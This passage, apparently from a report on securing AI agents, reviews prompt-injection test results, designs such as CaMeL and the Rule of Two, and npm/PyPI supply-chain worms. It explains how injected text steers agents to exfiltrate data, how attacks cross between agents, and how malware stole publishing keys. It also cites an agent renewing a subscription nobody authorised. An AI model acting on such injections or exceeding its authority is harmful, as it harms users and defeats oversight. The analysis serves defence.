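| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% (9 scenarios) | 0% (none) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% (71 scenarios) | 0% (none) |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is optimistic in its title but notes that the attack success rate was zero only with auto mode on. The table suggests that auto mode explains most of this result. It also reduced the success rate against Mythos 5 from nearly a third of attempts to zero, and only one attempt succeeded against Opus 4.8 with auto mode on. Without safeguards, Sonnet 5 was more resistant than Opus 5, failing only about a quarter as often.

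The result is still impressive, since auto mode stopped every otherwise successful attack on three models and all but one on the fourth, which is unlikely to be luck. It also compares well with the coding test, where Opus 4.8 had a 2.09% failure rate with probes alone. The added check on actions probably explains much of the difference, though the two tests use different attacks. VentureBeat observed that Opus 4.8's results varied by an order of magnitude between kinds of use, so a rate measured in one product may be a poor guide to the rate in another.

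But a rate of zero in 129 scenarios doesn't establish a rate of zero elsewhere. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of those that users meet, the result would be compatible with successful attacks in up to about 2.3% of scenarios, at the 95% confidence level. (The 1,290 attempts would give a much lower limit, but only if they were independent.) The scenarios are not a random sample, because Anthropic selected them to make sure that the agent always saw the attack. This makes the test harder than ordinary browsing in one respect.

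Measured resistance also depends on what the attackers can do. Anthropic says that its adaptive tests let attackers refine their attacks by interacting with the model, but it doesn't make clear whether the browser attackers could do this against auto mode. It argues that real attackers have a harder time, because they don't know the details of the system they are attacking and repeated attempts may expose them. This is true of a company's private agent, but if a product is on public sale, an attacker can buy a copy, practise on it unnoticed and release only the attack that works.

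Anthropic has reported an attack success rate of zero before, in its 2025 computer-use test of Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, even when the attacker had 200 attempts. It said then that it would develop stronger attacks. In the later version of that test, attacks on the newer Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.14% of attempts, and at least once in half of the scenarios. Better attacks are a likely explanation, though the model may have been weaker in some way.

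Evidence from outside the browser test also suggests that the problem isn't solved. Auto mode missed some plainly dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of human approval, and Johann Rehberger's attack on Claude Code got past it with Opus 5. That attack shows that an attacker can make a harmful action look acceptable to the action classifier, though it doesn't refute the browser result because it targeted a programming agent.

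*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), a post on security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, makes a more modest claim in its title and calls Anthropic's chart "interesting". That wording fits the evidence better. Auto mode makes known kinds of browser attack much rarer, but its classifiers must judge each case and can be wrong, unlike fixed limits a designer can place on an agent's access.

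Users also get the measured protection only if they turn auto mode on. Claude Cowork, the Anthropic product used in the browser test, always runs probes, but Anthropic reported no browser results for probes alone. The browser results also don't show how often auto mode blocks something the user wanted. A more demanding test would let outsiders attack the finished product and pay them for what they find. Anthropic had run such a programme for earlier models and was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published that model's results.

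## System designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do

Training and filtering make injections less likely to fool a model. Designers can also assume that an injection will eventually succeed, and limit what the agent can do afterwards.

### Rules for combining an agent's powers

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent can access private data, reads text the attacker can influence, and can send data out, so removing any one of these prevents the theft. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names this combination and advises users to avoid it entirely.

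The means of sending data out is the hardest of the three ingredients to recognise, because almost any request to the outside world can carry data. An agent can put stolen text in the web address of an image it loads or of a link it shows the user to click. A single tool can also supply all three ingredients. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It let an agent open private code, publish proposed changes and read public messages that anyone could post.

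Willison lists more than a dozen commercial products with flaws of this kind. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route an attacker could use to send stolen data out. But a user who connects one company's email tool to another company's browser tool has no vendor to make that fix.

The trifecta describes theft, but the resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration caused harm without stealing anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both kinds of harm. It lists three properties: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change something or communicate externally. An agent may have at most two of them within a session, which starts with an empty context. If it needs all three, it must have human supervision or some other reliable check.

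Meta suggests that an email assistant read mail only from trusted senders, have no access to real data, or send mail only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The first option fails if a trusted sender forwards an attacker's text. Often the task determines which property must stay. An agent reviewing a stranger's code has to read that code, so the designer must instead remove its access to secrets or to the network, according to lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin.

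An agent can also give up a capability partway through a task. For example, it might research a subject on the web, then lose its outside connections before it opens internal files. Any injection it picked up remains in its context but can no longer make it send the files anywhere. This protection applies only within the session, since injected text can persist in the agent's saved notes.

According to Meta, an agent that reads untrusted text and can act can't do meaningful harm if it has no access to anything sensitive. This is true only if "sensitive" covers everything the agent could damage. An agent with no private data could still post an attacker's message on a company's public account, so that account has to count as sensitive.

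David C recommends a stricter rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who emails a company can't delete its files, so an agent that has read the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either. This removes the confused deputy problem, because the agent has no privilege that the text's author lacks.

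The rule can also stop the agent from doing its job. A recruiter's screening system could not add anyone to the interview list after reading a CV, because candidates have no right to change that list. To keep the system useful, a designer has to separate the part that reads untrusted text from the part that acts.

### How CaMeL handles an email

Willison proposed such a separation in 2023 and called it the Dual LLM pattern. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never receives outside text. A quarantined model processes the outside text and has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by variable name, and ordinary code fills in the real values when it runs each step.

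Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model can write a plan from this request alone:

1. Find the latest meeting notes.
2. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address from them.
3. Have the quarantined model extract the document's name.
4. Fetch the document with that name.
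5. Send it to the address.

An attacker who can edit the notes might add an instruction to forward the user's whole mailbox. This would fail, because the plan has no such step and the quarantined model can't send mail. But the attacker could get the quarantined model to return a different address. The assistant would then follow its plan exactly and send the document to the attacker.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich pointed out this gap in 2025 and designed CaMeL to close it. As Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a special interpreter runs the program. The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to each value, which can record where the value came from and who may read it. It also tracks which values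 derive from which others, so it can trace the address in step 2 to notes that other people can edit.

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies. A policy for sending email might require a recipient the user already trusts. If the extracted address meets that condition, the document goes out without interruption. Otherwise, the interpreter can prompt the user for approval. The check doesn't depend on the quarantined model, which the attacker may have fooled completely. Security engineers call this approach information-flow control because it restricts where data can go based on where it came from.

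This policy gives the document's name less protection. An attacker could make the assistant send Bob a different document, and if Bob is allowed to read both, the interpreter's label check would not block it.

### CaMeL's guarantee and its cost

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, defines the guarantee as control-flow integrity. An agent has this if its choice and order of tool calls follow a plan determined by the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. CaMeL provides control-flow integrity for a single agent, and its policies also limit the data that goes into each call.

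Outside data can still determine which branch of the plan the agent takes. Suppose the plan is to pay an invoice if it is overdue and file it otherwise. An attacker who marks the invoice as overdue gets it paid without adding a step to the plan. This attack, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering, doesn't violate the guarantee.

Debenedetti and colleagues claimed that CaMeL "effectively solves" the AgentDojo test. Peters-Gill and colleagues write that CaMeL was much more secure on that test than spotlighting or prompt sandwiching, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. Their own tests provide newer figures for both security and task completion in systems where a coordinating agent delegates work to specialised agents.

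They found that protecting every agent with CaMeL did not protect the whole system. In one test, a user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service. One agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent followed its plan and pasted the summary into a request to a third agent that handled messages. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so its privileged model read the planted text and added a step that sent the email.

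Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, makes agents pass instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent passes only the instruction to its privileged model. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, with 949 attack cases for each model and set-up. They enabled no security policies, so the results measure only the effect of the fixed plans. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

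| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All the attacks that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent exploited the gap between agents.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested how these defenses affect agents' performance on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, leaving out those that no agent could complete as written. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two most capable models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points across all the models, but by less than one point for those two.

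Part of the difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before that output exists, while an ordinary agent can call the tool and look at the result. CaMeL performed reasonably well only after the researchers added a description of what every tool returns.

This test understates CaMeL's value for a model like GPT-5.5, which resisted every attack without it. On these figures, CaMeL's benefits for GPT-5.5 don't seem to justify its drawbacks, but the attacks came from a fixed list, and CaMeL's guarantee also applies to attacks that nobody has tried yet. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that large adaptive tests have broken every leading model examined.

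### Six design patterns and some relatives

CaMeL is one example of a wider approach. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text it reads can't trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through planted data, which the model never reads |
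| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change what goes into a call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer for that document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads outside text | Corrupt the values that the second model returns |
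| Code then execute | The model writes its plan as a program, as in CaMeL | Corrupt values, unless a policy blocks their use |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Influence the query made from the prompt |

For CV screening, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest map-reduce. An isolated model scores each CV, and the system ranks the candidates by their scores. A hidden line can raise the score of the CV that contains it but can't lower anyone else's. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a candidate could also get a higher score with a particularly good-looking CV. However, a hidden line may work for someone with no relevant experience, and the recruiter could still interview the wrong person.

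Other designs share parts of CaMeL's approach. According to *CARI* (2026), FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity also label data and restrict where it can go, while IsolateGPT runs untrusted extensions in separate environments. VIGIL and AttriGuard check an action before it takes effect, by validating it or by working out whether untrusted text caused it. Progent lets a developer write rules for which tools an agent may use and how.

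Tests of Progent have given very different results. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an automated, adaptive attacker that saw only whether its injections worked. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five of the defences stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, but the adaptive attacker got past all of these except Progent. In *INFUSE* (2026), which tested agents that run shell commands, Progent did not clearly reduce successful attacks, and it cut the agents' usefulness by 64–75% on three of the four models measured.

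The tools may explain much of the difference. A developer can easily write a rule that allows an agent to check a bank balance but not to make a transfer. A shell command can do almost anything on a computer, so a rule for shell commands tends to be either too loose or too strict. INFUSE also tested a simplified check based on CaMeL and found no clear benefit. That result doesn't apply to the full CaMeL system, because the simplified version left out the interpreter and the quarantined model.

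### Checking what the model sends out

Ordinary code can also check a model's output before anyone receives it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including an access token, in a chatbot's hidden prompt. An automated attacker then tried to extract them, making ten attempts per round and learning from the responses. The study tested nine configurations, including one with no defence. Only the two with an output filter, which blocks any response containing a piece of the hidden prompt, never leaked anything.

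The other defences looked good at first. In the first 25 rounds, the attacker extracted only part of the hidden prompt from any of them. Each defence used alone eventually gave up nearly everything, after between 39 rounds for a screen on the user's input and 277 for security rules repeated at both ends of the prompt. The two configurations with the filter then survived three more runs of 500 rounds each. (Deep and colleagues give the total as 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 make 30,000.)

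This is weaker evidence for output filtering than it seems. The filter looks for exact pieces of the prompt, and the researchers detected leaks in much the same way, so they were unlikely to record a leak that the filter missed. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrased prompt or an encoded secret would have passed both checks. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

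The task was also unusually easy to defend. The attacker was the user, who sent single messages rather than holding a conversation and wanted three strings that the defender knew exactly. A company can't list every sentence in its email that must stay private, and a filter on a chatbot's replies doesn't stop an agent from making a payment.

When Deep and colleagues combined all the defences except the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. Judging by the scores, none of these leaks included a secret, only the chatbot's assigned name or fragments of its instructions. Keeping secrets out of prompts, as they recommend, is still better than any of the nine configurations, because a model can't reveal a password it never received.

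### Sandboxes and mistaken rules

A sandbox limits which files a program can open, which computers it can contact and which other programs it can run. UT Austin's slides give the example of a coding agent that tries to read a user's login keys and send them to an outsider. Limits on files stop the agent from reading the keys, and limits on the network stop it from sending them. Either limit is enough to keep the keys from the outsider, but using both protects the user if one has a flaw.

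In an example from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, but the code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The repository's rules block both changes. The agent can propose a fix but can't merge it into the main code. An injection may still lead the agent to do useless work or propose something harmful, but the damage doesn't reach the company's live systems.

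These limits fail when a permission allows more than the designer realised. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn against giving an agent the standard "find" command, which searches for files but can also run code on the ones it finds. An agent allowed to contact GitHub to submit code might leak data in a comment there. EchoLeak similarly got data out through an approved Microsoft service. An update may also give a read-only connector the ability to change data. OpenAI recommends blocking such new functions until someone has reviewed them.

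A rule can work as written and still permit an unwanted action. OpenAI describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and renews it in order to keep working. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but the company now has a contract that nobody authorised. This could happen without an attacker. To prevent it, the company needs a rule about new commitments as well as one about payments.

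CaMeL has the same weakness, because its protection of data depends on policies that someone has to write and maintain. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, admits he finds such policies hard to think through. He hopes for a version with good defaults, so that ordinary users don't have to write policies themselves.

### Human approval

Many of these designs leave the decision to a person when the rules don't settle it. CaMeL may ask a person about an unknown address, and Meta requires human supervision for an agent with all three properties. But people often approve requests out of habit, as Anthropic's figures for Claude Code suggest.

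Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain why even an attentive person can miss an attack. An email draft may contain stolen data in invisible characters, and most people understand little of a shell command. A hijacked coding agent can also avoid asking permission to install a malicious package by adding the package to a program, since the developer may then install it when the program fails to run.

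Asking users fewer and more specific questions should help. CaMeL can let an email to a known address go out without asking. For an unknown address, it has the information to tell the user that the address came from the meeting notes, which is more useful than just asking whether to send an email. OpenAI recommends showing reviewers what an action would do, what it would affect and where any data would go, instead of only the name of a familiar service.

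### False content in a correct plan

None of these designs ensures that what an agent reads is true. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, a user asks an assistant to send the day's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans to read the calendar and email the schedule to the boss's address. An attacker who has put text in the calendar can't add a step or change the recipient, but can rewrite the schedule the boss receives. The email could also carry a new injection aimed at the boss's assistant.

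Meta counts misinformation in an agent's answer among the less serious results of prompt injection. That is often true, but the harm depends on what the user does with the answer. If an assistant's summary of an invoice gives the attacker's bank account and the user pays it, the money is lost just as if the agent had paid. Labeling the account number as coming from an outside email would warn a careful user, but wouldn't show whether the number is right.

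### Can open-ended agents accept these limits?

A fixed plan is more practical when the agent has little to learn along the way. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email and calendar assistant would lose little, because the text of an email should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. An agent that answers questions from a database loses more, because if the model can't see the results of its first query, it can't judge whether it needs another.

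The safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for a coding agent uses a quarantined model to reduce outside code and documentation to a strict list of functions. The main model never receives the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. The researchers conclude that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model, and recommend building agents for particular applications instead.

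Vague requests are a further problem. Ma and colleagues grouped tasks by how precisely the user specified them. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no specific action and told the agent to follow some piece of content, such as by handling the requests in an email. A planner can't set the steps of such a task in advance, because they depend on what the content says. Ma and colleagues add that people typically leave at least some details for the agent to fill in.

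Peters-Gill and colleagues are more optimistic, since more capable models tended to lose fewer completed tasks under CaMeL. Better planners should continue this trend by anticipating more situations. But each situation a plan allows for is another branch that an attacker may be able to select. At the extreme, a plan could tell the agent to read an email and carry out whichever of a hundred actions the sender requests. This would satisfy the definition of control-flow integrity, but nearly all the protection would have to come from the policies.

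Meta accepts that some valuable agents won't fit its rule, such as those that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions. It is researching whether other AI systems could supervise them. That would make such agents practical, but an attacker could try to fool the supervising model too.

An open-ended agent's effects are easier to limit than its steps. OpenAI's coding agent can read anything in the repository and change its approach freely, because the repository's rules stop it from merging the result. This works for code because a programmer can review and test a proposed change before it takes effect. It works less well for an agent that sends messages or payments all day, because these are hard to undo and checking each one would take much of the time the agent was meant to save.

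## How malicious code reaches users through software packages

The limits that protect users from a hijacked agent are also software, and developers build most software from packages that other people wrote. Attacks on packages are older than language models, but they threaten applications built on those models too. In March 2026 attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a library that many agent frameworks use to connect to hundreds of models.

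### What one install command trusts

When a developer installs an agent framework, the installer also downloads the other packages the framework needs, called its dependencies, and every package those dependencies need in turn. A developer who asked for one package may receive hundreds, most of them written by people they have never heard of.

Dependency lists often give a range of acceptable versions, or no version at all. The installer picks the newest one that fits, so two developers who run the same command a day apart can receive different code. Maintainers like this arrangement because a fix to one small package reaches everyone who depends on it without further work, but a malicious version spreads the same way.

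An npm package can also include an install script, for example to compile a component for the developer's type of computer. Traditionally, npm ran these scripts automatically. An install script runs with the developer's permissions, so it can read their login keys and stored passwords. A package without an install script gets the same access when a program loads it.

The developer also relies on every account that can publish one of these packages, and on the automated systems that build and release them. Even a small risk per package adds up. If a project has 500 dependencies and each has a one in a thousand chance of being hijacked in a given year, the chance that at least one is hijacked is about 39%. (This assumes that the hijackings are independent, but in practice one often leads to others.)

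### How package malware spreads itself

A worm is malware that copies itself to new victims without an attacker directing each step. A family of worms named Shai-Hulud, after the giant sandworms in the novel *Dune*, has struck npm repeatedly since September 2025. They work roughly like this:

1. A developer or an automated build installs an infected package, and its code runs.
2. The code searches the machine for passwords and keys and sends them to the attacker.
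3. If it finds a key for publishing packages, it looks up every package the key's owner can publish.
4. It adds itself to each of those packages and publishes the result as a small update.
5. Other people's installers fetch the update, and the process repeats on their machines.

Most victims don't publish packages, so they lose their credentials but don't spread the worm. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* (2026), to spread, the worm of August 2026 also needed a key that allowed publishing without a second login step, such as a code from a phone. Maintainers create such keys so that releases can run automatically. A worm can keep spreading with few of these keys, because one maintainer may control dozens of popular packages.

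Anyone can now adapt the worm because its source code is public. People claiming to belong to TeamPCP, a group linked to several of these attacks, released the code in May 2026, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. Several copycat campaigns followed.

Revoking stolen keys immediately, as victims normally would, can make matters worse. The Hacker News reports that the malware in the May wave checked every minute whether a particular key still worked, and deleted the user's files if it didn't. Marinho's *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (2026) gave the same warning about the August worm, although Chainguard's *The keyv and cacheable npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says nobody had confirmed a destructive trigger in that version. It is safer to disconnect the machine and copy its disk before revoking the keys, but this has to be quick, since the attacker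 can use them in the meantime.

### From Trivy to LiteLLM

Trivy is a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically in their build process, where it may have access to their credentials.

Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when attackers exploited a configuration mistake to steal an access token from Trivy's build system. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to publish a malicious release of Trivy.

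The attackers also altered versions that people were already using. Projects often refer to a build tool by a version tag, a label that points to a particular state of the tool's code. Anyone who controls the tool's repository can move the tag. The attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service, and copied the authors, dates and descriptions of the original changes onto their own. (Aqua Security elsewhere gives the number as 75.) Projects that used those tags began running the attackers' code without updating anything. The code stole credentials and then ran the real scan, so the results looked normal.

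LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build process. On 24 March someone uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing the project's release process and leaving its source code untouched. The LiteLLM team believes the compromise began with Trivy (*Security Update*, 2026). Willison also thinks the attackers probably used PyPI credentials stolen through Trivy.

The malicious code collected cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. NHS Digital (2026) warned that in one of the two versions, the code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. People who had never chosen LiteLLM could receive it as a dependency of an agent framework.

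The sources disagree about how long the versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital puts the quarantine almost three hours after the upload. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed or upgraded it over a period of more than five hours. Trend Micro (2026) attributes the discovery to a bug that made the malware start endless copies of itself and crash victims' machines. Without that bug, the malware might have run for much longer.

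### How attackers used TanStack's release process

On 11 May 2026, attackers compromised TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. Tanner Linsley of TanStack wrote a detailed post-mortem, which traeai's *Postmortem* (2026) reproduces.

That morning an attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code. One of the project's automated checks, which measured how a proposal would affect the size of the finished package, built the attacker's code without waiting for a maintainer's approval. The check's author had tried to limit what such code could do, but the limits did not cover the cache, where the build system keeps downloaded files for reuse. The attacker's code put malicious files there. Minutes later the attacker removed the changes from the proposal and closed it.

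Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated, harmless change, which started the release process. The process loaded the malicious files from the cache, and they ran and took its temporary credential for publishing to npm. A second accepted change started another release with the same cache. The two runs published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages within about six minutes. TanStack's build system recorded both runs as failures because the malware had broken the tests, and the project's normal publishing step never ran.

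Linsley writes that the attacker only combined techniques others had published, although InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) calls the attack sophisticated. The attack needed three separate weaknesses, and fixing any one would have stopped it. According to heise online's *After cyberattacks*, GitHub had been warning for years about the trigger that let the attacker's code run.

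Outside researchers reported the malicious packages within about half an hour. TanStack wasn't monitoring its own releases, and Linsley considers it lucky that the broken tests made the attack conspicuous. npm doesn't let maintainers remove a package that others depend on, so TanStack had to ask npm's staff to do it, which delayed the removal by hours.

The worm also reached packages from Mistral AI, a French developer of language models, and from Guardrails AI, which makes software for checking models' outputs. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was another victim. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the intrusion was limited to the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

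### ChainDrop and the counting of victims

On 4 August 2026 an attacker took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a small library for storing data. The attacker added malicious files to the project's main source code and immediately released a new version. The files contained a worm, which researchers named ChainDrop, and it then spread to packages from unrelated companies, including Deliveroo and the software company Qlik.

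When Chainguard published its report, nobody knew how the attacker had got into the maintainer's account, and neither the maintainer nor npm nor GitHub had commented publicly. Early reports on ChainDrop therefore came largely from security companies, many of which, including Chainguard, sell protection against such attacks.

Counts of the affected packages vary widely. Microsoft reported more than 400, while Chainguard mentioned figures from roughly 400 to over 2,200. Part of the difference arises because some figures count packages and others count versions, and a worm can publish several infected versions of one package. TechRadar's title gives a figure of over 1,300 packages, but its source, the security company Aikido, had counted 868 packages and 1,381 versions. The figure of 2,200 probably comes from the security company StepSecurity, which counted 444 packages and 2,212 versions, according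 to btw.media.

This doesn't explain why Aikido found almost twice as many packages as StepSecurity but far fewer versions. Either at least one of the lists was incomplete or the two companies used different criteria. The companies also counted while the worm was still spreading, and Chainguard notes that nobody had published a complete, independently verified list.

Counts for the May attack also differ, but because they cover different sets of packages. TanStack's figure of 42 includes only its own packages, whereas *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) gives at least 169 for the whole wave.

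None of these figures measures how many people were harmed. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports the packages' normal monthly downloads, most of which are of clean versions. Automated builds also download the same package repeatedly. Linsley's post-mortem lists as an open question how many people downloaded the malicious TanStack versions.

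### Pinned versions

A developer can pin a dependency by telling the installer to accept only one exact version. A lockfile also pins the dependencies of dependencies, and it usually records each package's hash, a short code calculated from the package's contents that changes if they do. A new malicious release then has no effect until someone updates the lockfile. Pinning protected users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with its dependencies.

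Pinning a build tool to a movable tag gives much less protection than pinning it to a commit hash, which nobody can redirect. In the Trivy attack, GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered tags, possibly because the attackers had locked them after moving them. Aqua Security recommends pinning build tools to commit hashes, and TanStack adopted this for its own build tools after the attack.

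But developers have to update their pins eventually, and may do so while a malicious version is available. A clean version also doesn't guarantee that the next one will be clean. Chainguard warned that keyv's source code still contained the malicious files after npm had restored the earlier versions, so even a release by the real maintainer could have included them.

### Waiting before using new releases

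A developer can also set the installer to ignore any version published in the last few days. npm has had this setting since version 11.10.0, according to Ampcus Cyber's *Chain Drop*. Aqua Security's commercial products benefited from a similar delay, because the company reviews each new version of Trivy before including it.

People discovered the first malicious packages in all three attacks within hours, so waiting even one day to install new versions would probably have protected most users from them. Waiting would not have helped projects that used the moved Trivy tags, because those tags had old version numbers.

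If everyone waited to install new releases, fewer people would run them early enough to notice a problem. Users discovered the malware in LiteLLM because it crashed their machines. But security companies also scan new releases automatically, and Elastic's scanner detected ChainDrop within two hours of the attack on keyv. Waiting therefore works best against malware that scanners can recognise. The backdoor that an attacker hid in the compression software XZ Utils in 2024 went unnoticed for about five weeks, longer than most people would wait to install an ordinary update.

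### Blocking install scripts

npm 12 blocks dependencies' install scripts unless the developer approves them. This would have stopped ChainDrop from running during installation. For the TanStack attack, GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) recommended turning the scripts off as a temporary extra precaution. Some packages need their scripts to work, so developers will have to approve a few, and some may approve them as carelessly as they approve agents' requests.

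Blocking scripts doesn't help against malicious code that runs when a program loads the package. The infected Guardrails AI package worked this way, and so did packages from the AsyncAPI project that attackers compromised in July, according to Microsoft (2026). Attackers will probably use this method more as npm 12 spreads. Even so, blocking scripts protects machines that install a package without running it, and gives scanners more time to find the malware. (ChainDrop could also run when a developer opened an infected project in some coding tools, without installing anything.)

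### Short-lived publishing credentials

Many maintainers publish with a permanent key, which a thief can copy and use from anywhere. With trusted publishing, the build service instead issues a temporary credential each time the release process runs, and the registry accepts it for that project's packages. If LiteLLM had allowed only this method, a stolen publishing key would have been useless, although someone who controlled a maintainer's PyPI account might have been able to change the settings.

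TanStack used trusted publishing, and the attackers got around it by running their code inside the release process while the credential was valid. Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs partly blamed TanStack's settings, which she said trusted the whole repository instead of one protected branch and release process. But according to TanStack, the malicious releases came from its official release process on the main branch. If so, narrower settings would not have stopped them.

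ChainDrop could also use trusted publishing to release infected packages, according to OSV (2026), a database of software vulnerabilities.

Linsley points out that nobody reviews individual releases once trusted publishing is set up. A maintainer asked to approve 84 new versions right after the tests had failed would have had good reason to refuse. Requiring approval slows releases, and if an attacker controls the maintainer's account, it helps only when a second person has to approve.

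### What an attestation proves

A provenance attestation helps against packages uploaded from outside the project's release process, as in the LiteLLM case. An installer that accepted only packages with an attestation from the right project would reject such an upload.

The malicious TanStack packages had valid attestations that met Build Level 3 of SLSA, a framework that grades how well a build process resists tampering. But the malware had entered through the cache, and the attestations couldn't show whether the release process had used only TanStack's code.

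The first ChainDrop packages also had valid attestations, but for a different reason. The attacker had put the malicious files in the source code, so the release process could work as intended and still produce an infected package. An attestation can therefore be accurate even when the source code or the build is malicious. It proves where a package came from, but users still have to decide whether to trust the people and machines that produced it.

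### Lists of components

A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their versions. It can greatly speed up the response to an attack, though it doesn't block one. After the LiteLLM attack, a company with up-to-date lists could search them for the two malicious versions. Others had to inspect individual machines or search old build logs. LiteLLM published scripts written by volunteers for searching the logs.

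These lists often leave out tools that the developer used to build the program. Trivy was not part of the software that LiteLLM supplied to its users, so even a complete list of LiteLLM's components could have omitted it. A list of a finished product also leaves out software that a developer installed on a laptop and deleted ten minutes later, which is enough time for it to steal a key.

### Thompson's argument about trust

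In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, gave a deeper reason why these attacks are hard to rule out. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. Thompson described how an attacker could change a compiler to add a secret password whenever it translated the program that checks passwords.

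Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this change. So Thompson added a second one, which made the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes whenever it translated itself. The attacker could then delete both changes from the source code, and every new version of the compiler translated with the old one would still contain the backdoor. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

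The TanStack attack was much simpler but had a similar result. The malicious packages differed from the project's published source code, so a careful reader of that code would have found nothing wrong.

Reproducible builds offer partial protection. A project arranges its build so that the same source code always produces an identical program, for example by leaving out the time of the build. Independent people can then build the program and compare their copies with the official one. If an attacker tampers with a single build machine, the copies will not match.

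Comparing the published packages with their source code would have exposed the malicious TanStack versions, which contained a large file missing from the source. After LiteLLM was attacked, the project compared twenty earlier PyPI releases with the source code and found that all of them matched.

If everyone uses the same corrupted compiler, their builds will match and all contain the backdoor. David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling to test for this. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been corrupted, the final program should be identical to the one it produces from its own source code. A hidden change in the suspect compiler would make the two programs differ, unless the second compiler contained the same change.

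People can check that a program they didn't build matches its source code, so Thompson's conclusion is too strong if it means that they can never check such a program. But the source code itself may be malicious. In the attack on keyv, an independent build would have reproduced the malware. To catch malicious source code, somebody has to read it and understand what it does, and few users can do this for hundreds of dependencies that keep changing.

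### Security fixes that cannot wait

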